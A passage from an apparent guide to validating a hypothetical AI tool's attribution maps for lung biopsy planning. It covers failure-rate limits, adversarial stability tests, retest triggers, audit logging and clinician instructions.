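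The limit applies only to patients like those in the sample. If 30 of the 300 had lesions under 1.5 cm and there were no failures among them, the limit for small lesions is 9.5%. A hospital whose patients mostly have small lesions can't rely on the overall figure. If the results for the three image conditions come from the same 300 patients, they also can't be combined into 900 passes to bring the limit down to 0.33%. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering such dependence.

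The worst-case result also depends on how well the search finds damaging changes. If it finds one in only half of the X-rays where one exists, no failures in 300 X-rays means that up to 2% of patients could be vulnerable. A tester can roughly gauge the search's strength by trying it on a map known to be fragile, such as a plain gradient map of the same network. If the search can't change even that map, finding no failures in the product is very weak evidence that its maps are stable.

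A low failure rate also does not protect against an attacker who can choose the patient. At a rate of 1%, about five of every 500 patients a year would have X-rays that an attacker could exploit with a small change. Someone who wanted to harm one particular patient would probably fail, but someone who only wanted to discredit the product could search until they found one of the five.

### When the tool fails a test

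Suppose the invented tool's map covers the lesion in all 300 unaltered X-rays and all 300 compressed ones, but the worst-case search moves it off the lesion in 21 of 300. That is a failure rate of 7%, with an upper limit of about 10%, so the claim about tampering is false and the map can't go into use on the original terms.

The hospital could restrict how the AI system is used. If the system rejects any X-ray without a valid signature from the scanner, the claim no longer depends on the map withstanding tampering in transit, but it now needs evidence that the signature check works. The hospital might also exclude small lesions, if most of the 21 were small. But a group chosen because it had few failures will look safer than it is, so the tester has to confirm the result on new patients.

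Changing the method may be the better choice for biopsies. Savage and colleagues' framework matches targeted biopsy with explanations that locate the disease, such as a box or an outline. A network trained to draw that outline would need its own accuracy tests. If the developer only switches to a smoother attribution method, it must repeat both the faithfulness and the stability tests.

| Result | Decision |
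|---|---|
| The map misses lesions on unaltered X-rays | Remove it from biopsy planning |
| It moves under the hospital's compression | Change the compression setting or the map method, then retest |
| It moves only under the worst-case search | Accept only signed images, or change the method |
| It fails the weight or removal test | Change the method or remove the map, however stable it is |
| It fails mainly in one group of patients | Exclude that group, then confirm on new patients |
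| Radiologists choose worse sites with altered maps | Don't show the map for this use unless other controls prevent such alterations |

Most current attribution maps would probably fail in the first row. At the 31% miss rate that Chapagai and colleagues found for Grad-CAM at Stanford, the tool's map would miss about 94 of 300 lesions on unaltered images. The image findings in that study were not all possible cancers, so this tool's miss rate could differ, but it would have to be far lower to pass. Unless a maker has much better evidence, the sensible decision is to leave the attribution map out of biopsy planning.

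### When to test again

A safety case applies to the system that the testers examined, so it should list the changes that end its validity. AMLAS repeats its deployment stage for every update to the component. For the biopsy tool, these triggers are proposals:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version | Every test of the map, and the trial if the maps look different |
| New map method | Every test of the map, and the trial |
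| New scanner or scanner setting | Coverage tests and the worst-case search, on X-rays from that scanner |
| New compression setting or resizing step | Coverage tests and the worst-case search, using the new setting |

The hospital should switch the map off until the new results are in. It should also use new patients for major retests, because a developer who sees the same 300 X-rays each time may end up tuning the tool to them.

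Vendors don't always announce small updates. A hospital can detect many of them by running the same 20 X-rays every month and comparing the maps with the stored originals. If the method uses no random numbers, or always uses the same ones, the maps should normally be identical, and a difference means something in the system has changed. This check can't reveal a change in the patients, so the hospital must also monitor the assumptions in the claim, such as lesion size. Gigiu likewise proposes tracking whether explanations drift after deployment.

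### What to log

When a biopsy goes wrong, investigators need to know what the radiologist saw and how the system produced it. A saved picture of the map answers only the first part. Tejani, Kohli and colleagues (2026) discuss the storage of AI results and its medicolegal implications in the journal *Radiology*. For attribution maps, the first seven items of Sarpong and Commey's checklist make a good starting list. Together with what the clinician did, each log entry should include:

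- the X-ray as it left the scanner, and the exact pixel values that the network received
- the model and software versions, the score, and which finding the map explained
- the map method, its baseline and settings, and any random seed
- the raw map scores, the colour settings and the picture on the screen
- when the radiologist opened the map, the site they preferred beforehand and the site they finally chose

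Storage space is a weak reason for leaving out the pixel values. A network input of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 200 kilobytes at four bytes per pixel, so storing the inputs for 100,000 X-rays a year would take about 20 gigabytes annually.

With these records, an investigator can narrow down the cause. If rerunning the logged input doesn't reproduce the displayed map, someone altered the map or the software changed. If rerunning it does reproduce the map but the scanner's original gives a different one, the image changed between the scanner and the network, through tampering, compression or resizing. If both give the same misleading map, the likely causes are the model, the map method or a poor original scan. The investigator can trust this comparison only if someone who tampers with the archive can't also edit the log.

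AMLAS adds a different kind of log, which the developer starts before deployment. It lists the errors the developer expects and helps the hospital plan a response to each. One entry for the biopsy tool might be "map marks a rib next to the lesion", with the response "confirm the site on CT".

### What to tell clinicians

The instructions have to be short enough to appear beside the map. If the biopsy tool passed its tests, they might read:

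> The colours show what affected the tool's score, not how likely cancer is. You should choose a biopsy site from the X-ray and CT before you open the map. If the map marks somewhere else, you should check that area, but you should not move the biopsy site because of the map alone. If you are unsure, you should ask a second radiologist. If the map marks the site you chose, you should still check the rest of both lungs, because unmarked areas can contain cancer. In each test, the map covered the lesion in all 300 patients, but it could still miss up to 1 in 100. We have not tested it in patients with more than one lesion.

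Wording like this also needs testing with radiologists, since following it may go against their habits. Software can enforce the second instruction by hiding the map until the radiologist has recorded a site. A button beside the map should let radiologists report it as suspicious, and pressing the button should exempt the full log entry from routine deletion.
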